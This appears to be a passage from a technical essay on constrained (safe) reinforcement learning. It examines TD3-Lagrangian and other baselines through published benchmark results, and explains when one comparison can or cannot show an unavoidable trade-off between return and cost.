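Under the plain formula, how long the cost can stay above the limit depends on η. Each update changes λ by at least η(J_c − d), so summing over N updates gives

average excess cost ≤ (λ_N − λ_0) / (ηN).

If λ has climbed steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 updates with η = 0.0001, the cost has averaged 10 above the limit. With η = 0.001, the same rise would mean an average excess of only 1. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove a version of this bound for their own method in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. They cap λ, and the bound holds only while λ stays below the cap.

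The settings listed for one baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, suggest how slowly a multiplier can change. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, λ, to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. On the Circle tasks, λ starts at 0.001, and Adam adjusts its logarithm by about 0.0001 per completed episode. Three million training steps make 3,000 full episodes, so λ could grow by a factor of about e^0.3, to roughly 0.00135. If the list describes the runs accurately, this baseline trained with almost no penalty on cost.

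Even a fast multiplier doesn't help if the cost critic misjudges which actions are dangerous. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) explains why the critic tends to underestimate cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The actor picks whichever action has the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9, even though the critic is unbiased for each action.

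The target for the previous step includes this low estimate, so the error accumulates. If choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost lowered the estimate by 1 at every step, the total error at γ = 0.99 would approach 100, the highest possible discounted cost when each step costs at most 1. Off-policy data makes the problem worse because the buffer may contain few examples of the actions the current policy prefers.

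Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's error in SAC-Lagrangian on PointButton2 and on the Velocity task with the one-legged Hopper. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its actual discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies often exceeded the limit. They then trained several cost critics and used the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation to train the actor. This removed the underestimation and lowered costs, so at least part of the original excess came from the critic's error. The correction can also reduce reward, because the actor avoids safe actions whose cost estimates vary between critics.

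They also warn that a small error in estimated cost can move λ in the wrong direction if the algorithm compares that estimate with the limit. OmniSafe's TD3-Lagrangian avoids this by using measured costs for the comparison. Its actor is still vulnerable to critic errors that differ between actions, and the actor's search tends to find these errors. If the critic underestimated every action by the same amount, the ranking of the actions would stay the same and the actor would learn the same policy.

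*Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that when a task combines positive rewards with negative costs, errors in the value estimates affect the two terms unequally, so training may overemphasise one of them. Periodically resetting the networks is one remedy.

Rare costs make the critic harder to train. If a policy incurs a cost of 25 in 1,000 steps, a batch of 256 steps from that policy contains about six unsafe ones. Some experiments have far fewer. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses TD3-Lagrangian as a baseline with a binary cost for failing to reach a goal region and stay there. If such a cost came only at the last step of a 1,000-step episode, fewer than a quarter of batches would contain a failure, even if every episode failed. A critic that predicted almost no cost anywhere would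 then have a low training loss.

### Where OmniSafe's results fit the pattern

TD3-Lagrangian ends with both a high return and a high cost on fewer tasks than its use as a high-reward, high-cost baseline suggests. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives results for ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each cell in the table below shows the average return, then the average cost. The last column is TD3 with a PID multiplier, which reacts to the current excess over the cost limit and its trend, as well as to the excess accumulated so far.

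| Task | TD3 | TD3-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | TD3-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 5,247 / 912.9 | 1,944 / 63.3 | 1,271 / 33.3 | 1,897 / 5.7 | 2,410 / 44.5 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 11,246 / 981.3 | 2,741 / 10.5 | 2,743 / 0.3 | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,696 / 35.9 |
| Hopper Velocity | 3,404 / 973.8 | 929 / 40.7 | 1,093 / 15.0 | 963 / 20.2 | 1,226 / 46.9 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 5,798 / 255.4 | 5,752 / 10.7 | 2,060 / 19.7 | 5,940 / 17.6 | 6,179 / 5.6 |
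| Swimmer Velocity | 98.4 / 115.3 | 15.6 / 13.3 | 13.2 / 28.3 | 11.0 / 22.7 | 28.6 / 22.5 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 3,035 / 606.5 | 2,996 / 22.5 | 2,239 / 33.4 | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,770 / 6.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 44.6 / 383.4 | 34.4 / 2.3 | 33.3 / 20.7 | 31.4 / 22.3 | 34.8 / 47.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 36.3 / 69.7 | 7.3 / 33.8 | 22.8 / 17.3 | 10.8 / 22.7 | 27.3 / 9.5 |
| PointCircle1 | 115.2 / 391.1 | 83.1 / 7.8 | 70.7 / 22.0 | 83.7 / 12.8 | 71.0 / 0.0 |
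| PointGoal1 | 27.3 / 51.4 | 25.3 / 28.0 | 17.2 / 20.3 | 21.5 / 19.2 | 18.8 / 12.2 |

TD3-Lagrangian's average cost exceeds the limit on Ant, Hopper, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. On the first three, its return is also low, at 37, 27 and 20 per cent of plain TD3's, and other constrained methods earned higher returns at lower cost. On CarGoal1, TD3-PID earned nearly four times the return at less than a third of the cost. On Ant, a version of DDPG with a PID multiplier earned a higher return than TD3-Lagrangian, 2,078, at a cost of 18.2, which is within the limit.

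TD3-Lagrangian fits the description of a high-reward, high-cost baseline only on PointGoal1. There it kept 93 per cent of plain TD3's return at 54 per cent of TD3's cost, and no other constrained method in the table matched its return. But its average cost of 28 is only 3 above the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 15.75. If that is the standard deviation between independent runs, it would take about 110 runs to reduce the standard error to 1.5 and distinguish 28 from 25 with reasonable confidence.

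On the other six tasks, TD3-Lagrangian met the cost limit on average. On Humanoid and Walker2d, it did so while keeping about 99 per cent of plain TD3's return. Yifru and Baheri also report safe policies with high returns from a modified TD3-Lagrangian in their case studies. Anyone who wants to use TD3-Lagrangian as a high-cost baseline therefore has to train it on the task in question and check both its return and its cost.

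### Settings to fix before training

TD3-Lagrangian should train with the same cost limit as the method under comparison. Otherwise, part of the difference in return may come from the more permissive limit. Simsir and colleagues, for example, disclosed that they kept one baseline, RESPO, at its original training limit of zero while most other methods had a limit of 25. With a limit of zero, J_c − d is never negative because cost is never negative, so under the plain formula the multiplier λ can rise but never fall.

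The initial multiplier and its step size need tuning for each task. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that large values can lower reward and small ones can lead to violations. Simsir and colleagues found that the step size was harder to transfer between tasks than any other setting they tuned. They used 0.005 on the Circle tasks, 0.055 on CarGoal1 and 0.1 on Swimmer, where episodes always run to full length, so the multiplier gets relatively few updates. A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline as much as the new method and reporting the optimiser and update frequency along with η.

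OmniSafe's example script trains with five random seeds, and Simsir and colleagues used six. With any number of seeds, return and cost are worth reporting as a pair for each one. TD3-Lagrangian's cost on CarGoal1 was 33.8 with a standard deviation of 31.0. That average could come from some runs that avoid hazards almost entirely and others that incur a cost above 60, in which case it wouldn't describe either group.

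The training budget can affect safety as well as reward. OmniSafe trained for one million steps on most Velocity tasks and for three million on the Goal and Circle tasks, where it notes that off-policy methods need more steps to estimate values accurately. On Humanoid, its off-policy algorithms didn't violate the limit after one million steps. OmniSafe notes that the robot might not have fully learned to run by then, so it reports results at three million steps. Runs with the same number of steps can also differ in how many network updates they make. On PointGoal1, Simsir and colleagues ran one baseline with ten updates per step and their own method with 0.25.

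An unconstrained TD3 run shows roughly how much return is available without the limit and how far cost has to fall, which gives a second reference point. It should use the same code, network sizes, seeds and budget as the TD3-Lagrangian run, because results vary a great deal between implementations. On Ant, OmniSafe's TD3 earned 5,247 and the version in Stable-Baselines3, another library, earned 3,079. On Swimmer, OmniSafe's earned only 98, while Stable-Baselines3, which tunes its settings for each task, earned 247. Malaniya and colleagues likewise pair TD3 with TD3-Lagrangian and PPO with PPO-Lagrangian, so that the underlying algorithm stays the same.

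Plain TD3 does not always find the policy with the highest return, however. On Humanoid, TD3-PID earned a higher return at a cost of 5.6. The second anchor also allows a simple check of the code. With λ held at zero, TD3-Lagrangian's actor objective reduces to TD3's, so the two should perform about equally well.

### Failures that look like a trade-off

Some failed runs end with a high return and a high cost, and others with a low cost and almost no return. Plotted together, they can look like the two ends of a trade-off frontier. Simsir and colleagues describe two failures of SAC-Lagrangian that could be mistaken for such a frontier.

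The first concerns the cost critic. At γ = 0.99 the discounted cost must lie between 0 and 100, but without a floor at zero, the critic's estimate fell to about −800 and the return collapsed. The actor kept moving towards actions with lower estimated costs, and nothing stopped those estimates from becoming negative. Once they did, the term −λQ_c added a false bonus to the actor's objective, which could outweigh any real reward. Simsir and colleagues fixed this by preventing the critic's estimate from going below zero. OmniSafe's TD3-Lagrangian has no such floor in its cost target, so it could have the same problem.

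The second failure came from the actor's learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network. On PointGoal1, raising it from 0.000005 to 0.0003 brought the return close to zero. The Velocity and Circle runs used the higher rate, so it isn't unreasonable in general, but on PointGoal1 the actor probably changed faster than the critics could adjust. A researcher who had tried only the higher rate might have concluded that safe policies on this task get almost no return.

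The logs usually reveal these failures, along with several others that follow from the way the algorithm works.

| Failure | Typical result | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic has no floor | Return collapses | Estimated cost is below 0 |
| Actor learns too fast | Return near zero | Return stays flat while λ is near zero, and also in a plain TD3 run with the same learning rate |
| Multiplier is too slow | High return, cost above the limit | λ is small and still rising when training ends |
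| Multiplier reaches its ceiling | Cost above the limit | λ is flat at the ceiling |
| Multiplier overshoots | Low return, cost far below the limit | λ stays high long after cost has fallen |
| Cost critic misses unsafe events | High return, cost above the limit | Episode cost and λ are high, but estimated cost is near zero |
| Episodes end early | Low return, low cost | Episodes are much shorter than 1,000 steps |

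With γ = 0.99 and a steady rate of unsafe events, the critic's cost estimate should be about a tenth of the total cost of a 1,000-step episode. If the logged episode cost is 60, the critic's average should be about 6, so an average of 0.5 would be far too low. The match won't be exact, because the critic's logged average covers states and actions from the replay buffer, including some from older policies.

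In tasks such as Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode. The robot then incurs no further cost, and OmniSafe's cost target sets all future cost to zero at that point, so a robot can lower its total cost by falling over. Simsir and colleagues ran CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with a setting that masks termination in the cost target.

OmniSafe trains the cost critic only if the `use_cost` option is on, but TD3-Lagrangian's actor uses the critic's output either way. With the option off, λ multiplies the output of an untrained network, so the actor receives penalties unrelated to the hazards. The log then has no entry for the cost critic's loss.

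A run that works properly can look unsafe or overcautious if researchers read the wrong cost. TD3-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier using the cost of training episodes, in which the robot adds exploration noise to its actions. A final test normally leaves the noise out. Simsir and colleagues found that training and test costs can differ appreciably, and reported both. OmniSafe logs them separately, but it records test costs only if the user requests evaluation episodes.

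## What the comparison can and cannot establish

Suppose researchers develop a new safe method that meets the cost limit on some task but earns little reward. They train TD3-Lagrangian on the same task and get much more reward, but also a much higher cost. They conclude that the task forces a choice between reward and safety, and that their method had to give up reward to stay safe.

The conclusion can be false even if both observations are correct, because it is a claim about every policy in a class, based on observations of only two policies.

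### Floors and ceilings

Call the safe policy A and the baseline policy B. Each result puts a floor under the true frontier:

R(J_c(A)) ≥ J_r(A) and R(J_c(B)) ≥ J_r(B).

But a claim that the target r is out of reach at the limit d means that R(d) < r. This is an upper bound on R(d), and training more policies can only raise the lower bound.

The baseline shows that a high return is reachable, so the safe method's low return doesn't mean that the robot is too slow or the task too hard. If the safe policy's cost is within the limit, the limit is attainable. Neither policy dominates the other, so anyone who had to deploy one of the two would have to choose between higher return and lower cost. The comparison doesn't rule out a third policy that dominates both.

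An unconstrained baseline's return is a lower bound on the best return possible, but papers sometimes describe it as an upper bound. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act from camera images, describes unconstrained PPO as setting upper bounds on reward and cost in all its environments. Yet a constrained method can earn more than an unconstrained baseline, as one did against TD3 on the Humanoid task in the OmniSafe results.

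### A third route through the fork

In the two-route fork, suppose the safe method always takes the long route, with a return of 4 and a cost of 0, and the baseline always takes the short one, with a return of 10 and a cost of 5. If these are the only routes, no policy can achieve a return of 8 within a cost limit of 1.

Suppose the task also has a route that neither method has tried, with a return of 9 and a cost of 0.5. The baseline's result is still (10, 5) and the safe method's is still (4, 0), but the robot can now meet the return target of 8 within the cost limit of 1 by taking the new route every time. The frontier becomes R(d) = 4 + 10d for d from 0 to 0.5 and R(d) = 9 + (d − 0.5)/4.5 for d from 0.5 to 5, so it rises steeply up to the new route and is almost flat after it.

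| Cost limit | R(d) with two routes | R(d) with three routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 9.11 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 9.56 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The two frontiers agree at costs of 0 and 5, the only costs at which the comparison has data. Each trained policy is optimal for its own cost in both versions of the task. So even with two perfect results, we couldn't determine what performance is possible at costs between 0 and 5.

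A dual certificate based on the two known routes also fails, because its maximum leaves out the best policy, the new route. At λ = 1.2, the known routes give a bound of 5.2, which wrongly rules out a target of 8. The new route scores 9 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 8.4, which raises the bound to 9.6.

A baseline's failure to find the third route is evidence that the route doesn't exist only if the baseline's objective favours that route. An algorithm that maximises reward alone takes the short route whether or not the third one exists, so its result is not evidence either way. TD3-Lagrangian also penalises cost. For any multiplier between about 0.22 and 10, the third route has the highest combined score, so a well-run TD3-Lagrangian that failed to find it would be some evidence against its existence. But TD3-Lagrangian tends to end with a high cost when its multiplier is too small or its cost critic misses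 unsafe events, and such a run is unlikely to find a safe route even if there is one. High-reward, high-cost runs are therefore often the least informative about the task.

The failure of several methods to find a policy that meets both the performance target and the safety limit may be stronger evidence that none exists than the failure of one. Suppose the probability that such a policy exists is 1/2, and that each method would find it half the time if it did. After one method fails, the probability falls to 1/3. After five fail, it is about 3 per cent if the methods fail independently, but still 1/3 if they all fail for the same reason.

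An algorithm can miss a route in this way even when the task isn't contrived. Wagner and colleagues give an example with two decisions. In the starting state, action a leads to a second state, where action b is safe and action a may incur a cost. The best safe policy takes a and then b, for a return of γ. An idealised version of CPO with a cost limit of zero starts with some probability of taking each action. As long as it sometimes chooses a in the second state, going there adds to the cost, so its updates never make the agent go there more often. Its return therefore can't exceed γ times its initial probability of taking a in the starting state. If that probability is one half, CPO gets at most half the return of the best safe policy.

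### How often a better policy turns up

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) used TD3-Lagrangian as a baseline on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. During actor training, when the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, the SGPC method samples nearby actions and pulls the actor towards one with a lower predicted cost. Adding this step to TD3-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian gives TD3-SGPC and SAC-SGPC.

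On six of the eight tasks, TD3-SGPC had both a lower return and a lower cost than TD3-Lagrangian. A reader might infer from this pattern that these tasks make the trade-off unavoidable. The table shows return, then cost, for the six tasks, with SAC-SGPC for comparison.

| Task | TD3-SGPC | TD3-Lagrangian | SAC-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 2,201 / 5.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| Hopper Velocity | 827 / 0.7 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
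| Humanoid Velocity | 5,926 / 0.8 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 23.3 / 9.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 29.5 / 14.4 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 33.8 / 8.8 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

On Hopper, SAC-SGPC reached a return of about 1,100 at a cost of 4, although the first two results alone would suggest that this return requires a cost far above the limit. SAC-SGPC also dominated TD3-Lagrangian on Ant, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and TD3-SGPC on CarGoal1. When trained on Ant with a stricter limit of 5, it achieved a return of 2,829 at a cost of 0.6, which dominates both TD3 policies in the table.

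No method dominated TD3-Lagrangian on Humanoid or PointButton1. The trade-off may be real on those tasks, but on Humanoid it is small, since SAC-SGPC kept about 99 per cent of the return with no measured safety cost. On the other tasks, some of the gaps are within two standard errors, with only five seeds. The table is therefore better evidence that dominating policies are common than that any particular policy dominates.

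Liu and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm causes the trade-off, and they don't argue that the tasks make it unavoidable. Once a policy is within the safety limit, the multiplier falls, the reward term dominates and the policy may exceed the limit again. They also suggest that reward critics trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may be unreliable for safe behaviour.

Sometimes the dominating policy comes from the same algorithm. On CarGoal1, with the same cost limit of 25, TD3-Lagrangian earned a reward of 7.3 at a cost of 33.8 in *OmniSafe*, but a reward of 29.9 at a cost of 27.3 in the results of Liu and colleagues. A researcher who treated OmniSafe's run as evidence about the task would have underestimated what even TD3-Lagrangian could do on it.

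Comparisons between other algorithms give similar results. In *HASARD*, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the cost limits but often earned the lowest reward, while P3O, another method based on PPO, earned noticeably more but exceeded the limit in several environments. PPO with a PID multiplier met the limits consistently and usually outperformed the other baselines. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports higher reward and lower cost than CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian across a range of safety thresholds. *SHAPO* (2026) reports that its changes to existing algorithms produced better combinations of return and cost in every setting, although part of its evidence concerns cost during training.

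*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a pattern close to the disputed one. It compares three ways of updating the multiplier in TRPO on CarCircle. The ordinary multiplier gave the highest reward with 496 safety violations, a PID multiplier gave 320 violations, and the proposed ADRC multiplier gave 132. The paper explains that agents trained with the ordinary multiplier learned to avoid the walls but not to stay inside the circle. This attributes their violations to incomplete learning, so it gives no reason to think that a high reward requires them.

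Many failures can share one cause. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports 343 experiments that used penalties in the reward to enforce three behavioural requirements. None produced a policy that both met the requirements and solved the task. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of searching over several penalty weights at once and to each requirement narrowing the set of acceptable policies. In the Arena environment, the paper's TD3-Lagrangian agent performed well and satisfied every constraint.

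Combining the two existing policies may also produce a better one. Choosing between them at random for each episode can only reach the straight line between their results, but switching within an episode can do better if each policy is good in different situations. At each step, the wrapper of Malaniya and colleagues uses a critic's estimate to choose between a trained policy and a fallback controller known to reach the goal, though its guarantee concerns reaching the goal rather than keeping cost below a limit.

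### The SB-TRPO study

Wagner and colleagues' study is a useful test of the inference because it covers many methods and tasks under one protocol. It compares SB-TRPO with ten other constrained methods on five level 2 navigation tasks and two Velocity tasks. The cost limit was 0 for every method that takes one. Each method was run with five seeds, for 20 million steps per run. The reported return and cost are averages over the last 50 training episodes.

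TD3-Lagrangian was not among the methods, but CUP plays the same role on the Goal tasks. CUP projects each policy update towards the feasible set, yet it ended with the highest return and the highest cost on both Goal tasks. FOCOPS also uses a projection, and P3O applies a cost penalty that grows to a fixed maximum. The table gives return followed by cost for SB-TRPO and five of the other methods.

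| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | CUP | FOCOPS | P3O | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 9.6 / 48 | 8.4 / 3.9 | 7.6 / 11 | 13 / 18 |
| PointPush2 | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | 0.18 / 25 | −0.29 / 35 | 0.30 / 15 | −0.65 / 9.3 |
| CarPush2 | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.03 / 85 | 0.07 / 35 | 0.38 / 28 | −0.21 / 6.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | 7.2 / 110 | 6.5 / 88 | 0.05 / 36 | 0.11 / 17 |
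| CarGoal2 | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | 6.1 / 110 | 6.0 / 86 | 0.73 / 40 | 0.29 / 16 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 0.0003 | 880 / 0 | 1,400 / 0.43 | 970 / 0.09 | 110 / 0.03 | 160 / 2.1 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.02 | 38 / 0.14 | 20 / 3.0 | 110 / 0.22 | 21 / 6.3 |

The PointGoal2 results are consistent with a trade-off. Return and cost both rise from CPO to SB-TRPO to CUP, so none of the three dominates another. But none of them met the cost limit of 0, so the study doesn't include a trained policy that is feasible at that limit, let alone the best one.

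A second version of SB-TRPO makes it doubtful that these points mark the limit of what is possible on PointGoal2. The results in the table come from a version that estimates the value of actions from the rewards and costs that followed them in recorded episodes. When Wagner and colleagues used learned critics instead, 51 per cent of episodes had no cost, compared with 15 per cent for CUP. The average return, with every unsafe episode counted as zero, was 5.0, compared with 0.95 for CUP. A change of estimator can therefore produce a policy far better than CUP on both measures. Dividing 5.0 by 0.51 gives an average return of about 9.8 in the episodes without cost, which is higher than CUP's overall return of 7.2. But those episodes may have had easier layouts, and this part of the study doesn't give the average cost, so it doesn't prove that a return of 7.2 is possible at a cost of 18.

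The results on the Push tasks don't fit a trade-off. SB-TRPO had the highest return on both tasks, while CUP had a lower return at three to six times the safety cost. CUP's result therefore can't show that a return higher than SB-TRPO's was available.

On CarCircle2, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 13 at a cost of 18, and SB-TRPO earned 7.5 at a cost of 0.28. This looks like another trade-off. PCPO, a variant of CPO that also uses projections, earned 12 at a cost of 4.4, while a random mixture of the other two policies with the same average cost would earn only about 8.8.

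On Hopper, the conclusion depends on the cost limit. CUP earned a much higher return than SB-TRPO, at an average cost of 0.43. With a limit of 0, CUP's policy is not feasible, so the two results don't show whether the task forces a trade-off. With the customary limit of 25, CUP's policy is easily feasible, so meeting the limit doesn't require a return as low as SB-TRPO's. CUP's policy also has a higher return and a lower cost than both the TD3-SGPC and TD3-Lagrangian policies, which Liu and colleagues trained on Hopper for one twentieth as many steps.

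On Swimmer, P3O had a higher average return than SB-TRPO (110 against 49) and a lower average cost (0.22 against 0.87). If these averages are accurate, P3O's policy dominates SB-TRPO's, and the task doesn't require a return as low as SB-TRPO's. This conclusion depends on using average cost as the measure of safety, because SB-TRPO kept more episodes entirely free of cost (98 per cent against 88).

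### What the spread over seeds tells us

The Swimmer averages are uncertain. The standard deviation of the return is 58 for P3O and 27 for SB-TRPO. If these describe variation between the five seeds, the difference of 61 in average return has a standard error of about 29, so P3O's lead is likely but not certain. SB-TRPO's cost has a standard deviation of 3.24, and the difference in average cost, 0.65, is less than half its standard error, so we can't tell which method has the lower average cost.

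The standard deviation of 3.24 is also too large to reflect only variability across seeds, which is how Wagner and colleagues describe the spreads. Five non-negative numbers with an average of 0.87 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.95, which occurs when four of them are zero. The reported spread must therefore also include variation between episodes or between stages of training. Separate results for each seed would show how much of it comes from differences between seeds.

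On PointGoal2 the difference is much clearer. CUP had a return of 7.2 ± 2.8 and a cost of 110 ± 28, while SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 ± 0.6 and a cost of 18 ± 6. If these spreads are variation between seeds, the gap in return is nearly four standard errors and the gap in cost is about seven. We can be confident that the two methods reach different combinations of return and cost. More seeds would measure those combinations more precisely, but would not provide evidence about a policy that neither method tends to find.

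The eleven methods are also not independent searches, because they used the same kind of policy, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and learned from the same kind of sparse cost signal. In the Goal tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost and so gets no warning. None of the methods achieved near-perfect safety on the harder tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to sparse costs and noisy gradient estimates, problems that affect all the methods. SB-TRPO kept improving on both reward and safety when they trained it for 125 per cent longer on a Button task, so the usual amount of training had not brought it to the frontier there.

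### The same two methods on two robots

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between two methods that does not persist when only the robot changes. We might expect it to persist if it came from the layout of goals and hazards. The paper studies policies whose network weights stay fixed after training and which adapt to a new task by using the record of earlier episodes as input.

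Two of the methods are Safe AD, which learns to imitate a teacher's whole history of exploring and then solving tasks, and CDT, which learns to choose actions given a desired return and a remaining cost budget. In the versions of PointGoal and CarGoal used here, the lidar is broken, so the robot can't sense a goal or hazard until it reaches it. An episode has a return of 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over three seeds.

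| Task | CDT return | CDT cost | Safe AD return | Safe AD cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.326 | 16.98 | 0.173 | 10.04 |
| CarGoal | 0.468 | 20.97 | 0.489 | 14.77 |

On PointGoal, CDT reached the goal nearly twice as often, at a cost about 70 per cent higher. This result alone could suggest that reaching the goal more often requires more contact with hazards. On CarGoal, CDT's cost was again higher, by about 40 per cent, but its return was slightly lower. With three seeds, the difference in return is too small to rank the methods, but there is no sign that the higher cost came with more success.

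In each pair, return and cost come from different sets of episodes. The robot attempts each new task 20 times. The return is the average over the last three attempts, when the policy has had time to adapt, and the cost is the average over all 20. A method that explores dangerously at first and then behaves safely would therefore appear less safe than its final behaviour. Because the lidar is broken, any conclusion also applies only to policies that can't see hazards in advance, and not to the standard Safety Gymnasium tasks.

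In another case from the study, better training data both raised return and lowered cost. Kwon and colleagues trained a version of Safe AD, with an added multiplier that adjusts between episodes, on two sets of teacher histories. The teacher always had the largest cost budget in one set, while its budget varied in the other. On CarGoal, the varied histories gave nearly twice the return at a lower cost. The task and algorithm were the same, so the worse result reflected the training data rather than a limit of the task.

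### What each outcome licenses

The table lists the possible results of comparing a safe method with a high-reward baseline at the same cost limit. Every row except the last assumes that the measured averages are accurate.

| Result | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline earns more but exceeds the limit, and the safe method meets it | The higher return is reachable and the limit is attainable, though not necessarily together | Whether another policy achieves both |
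| The baseline earns more at a higher cost, and both meet the limit | The limit doesn't force a return as low as the safe method's | How much more the limit allows |
| The baseline earns more at the same or a lower cost | The baseline dominates, so the task doesn't force the safe method's low return | How far both methods are from the frontier |
| The baseline earns no more and has a higher cost | The safe method dominates, and the baseline gives no evidence of a trade-off | Whether a higher return is reachable at any cost |
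| Both methods exceed the limit | Neither result shows that the limit is attainable | Whether any policy meets the limit, and what return it can earn |
| Any policy meets both the target and the limit | The claim of an unavoidable trade-off is false for that target, that limit and every class containing the policy | Whether the claim holds for a higher target or a stricter limit |
| The gap in return or cost is within the measurement error | The results don't establish which policy is better on that measure | Which of the other rows applies |

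## Tracing the frontier by varying the multiplier and the cost limit

Comparing one safe policy with one high-cost baseline leaves the frontier between their costs unknown. Researchers can fill it in with a sweep, training the same algorithm many times with different multipliers or cost limits and plotting each policy's return and cost.

Two points on the frontier can give a poor estimate of the returns between them, as Spoor and colleagues' results for the Hopper Velocity task show. PPO earned a return of 1,292 at a cost of 6.3 with one fixed multiplier, and 1,980 at a cost of 429 with another. A straight line between these results gives a return of about 1,320 at a cost of 25. But when the algorithm adjusted its multiplier to meet a limit of 25, it earned 1,683 at a cost of 24.5. More than half of the extra return came with the first 4 per cent of the extra cost. Interpolating between the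 two end points would therefore greatly overestimate how much return is lost at the customary limit of 25.

### Running a sweep

A sweep over fixed multipliers has five steps:

1. Choose multipliers evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and add a run with no penalty. The largest multiplier should bring the cost close to zero.
2. Train several seeds at each multiplier, with the same network, training budget and definition of cost throughout.
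3. Run each final policy for many episodes and plot its average return against its average cost. Show every seed, and the uncertainty in both directions.
4. Remove every policy that another one dominates. The rest form the empirical frontier for this algorithm.
5. Read the slope between neighbouring points, which is the return gained per extra unit of cost.

A policy is more likely to survive step 4 if its test episodes happened to go well. Running the surviving policies on fresh episodes corrects for this bias.

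*HASARD*, the benchmark for agents that act from camera images, includes a small sweep. Its PPOCost method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. In the Remedy Rush task, the agent collects health items and should avoid harmful ones. Four penalties gave these results:

| Penalty | Reward | Cost | Slope to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 2.27 |
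| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 3.05 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | – |

No policy here dominates another. As cost falls, each further unit of reduction lowers reward by more than the last, which gives the curve the concave shape of a true frontier.

The same numbers also test how well training worked. Suppose π₁ is the best policy for a penalty of λ₁, and π₂ is the best for a larger penalty λ₂. Each must score at least as well as the other on its own objective:

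J_r(π₁) − λ₁J_c(π₁) ≥ J_r(π₂) − λ₁J_c(π₂)

J_r(π₂) − λ₂J_c(π₂) ≥ J_r(π₁) − λ₂J_c(π₁).

If π₁ has the higher cost, rearranging gives

λ₁ ≤ (J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂)) / (J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)) ≤ λ₂.

The slope between two neighbouring policies should therefore lie between their penalties. In Remedy Rush, the slope between the policies for 0.1 and 0.5 is 1.38, nearly three times the upper bound of 0.5. Compared with the agent trained with a penalty of 0.1, the agent trained with 0.5 gave up 1.38 units of reward for each unit of cost it avoided, although its objective justified giving up at most 0.5. It scored 45.5 on that objective, while the agent trained with 0.1 would have scored 69.7. Across all six HASARD tasks, the slope between these two policies ranges from 1.2 to 18, always above the bound.

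Discounting could explain part of the discrepancy, since training maximises discounted totals and the table gives undiscounted ones. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the agents with larger penalties didn't maximise their objectives. This removes the main reason to expect these points to lie on the true frontier, though it doesn't prove that better policies exist at the same costs.

The range of multipliers needs as much care as their number. Kwon and colleagues tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, each about three times the one before, on policies that adapt to a new task without further training. They capped the adjustable multiplier at the largest value up to which the average final return stayed above 75 per cent of the return without a penalty. For a fixed multiplier, they considered values up to that cap whose return wasn't clearly below the unpenalised one, and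 chose the one with the lowest violation rate. On CarGoal, no tested value kept enough return to satisfy the rule, so they used 0.3, the smallest. The useful part of that curve probably lies between 0 and 0.3, where they tested no values.

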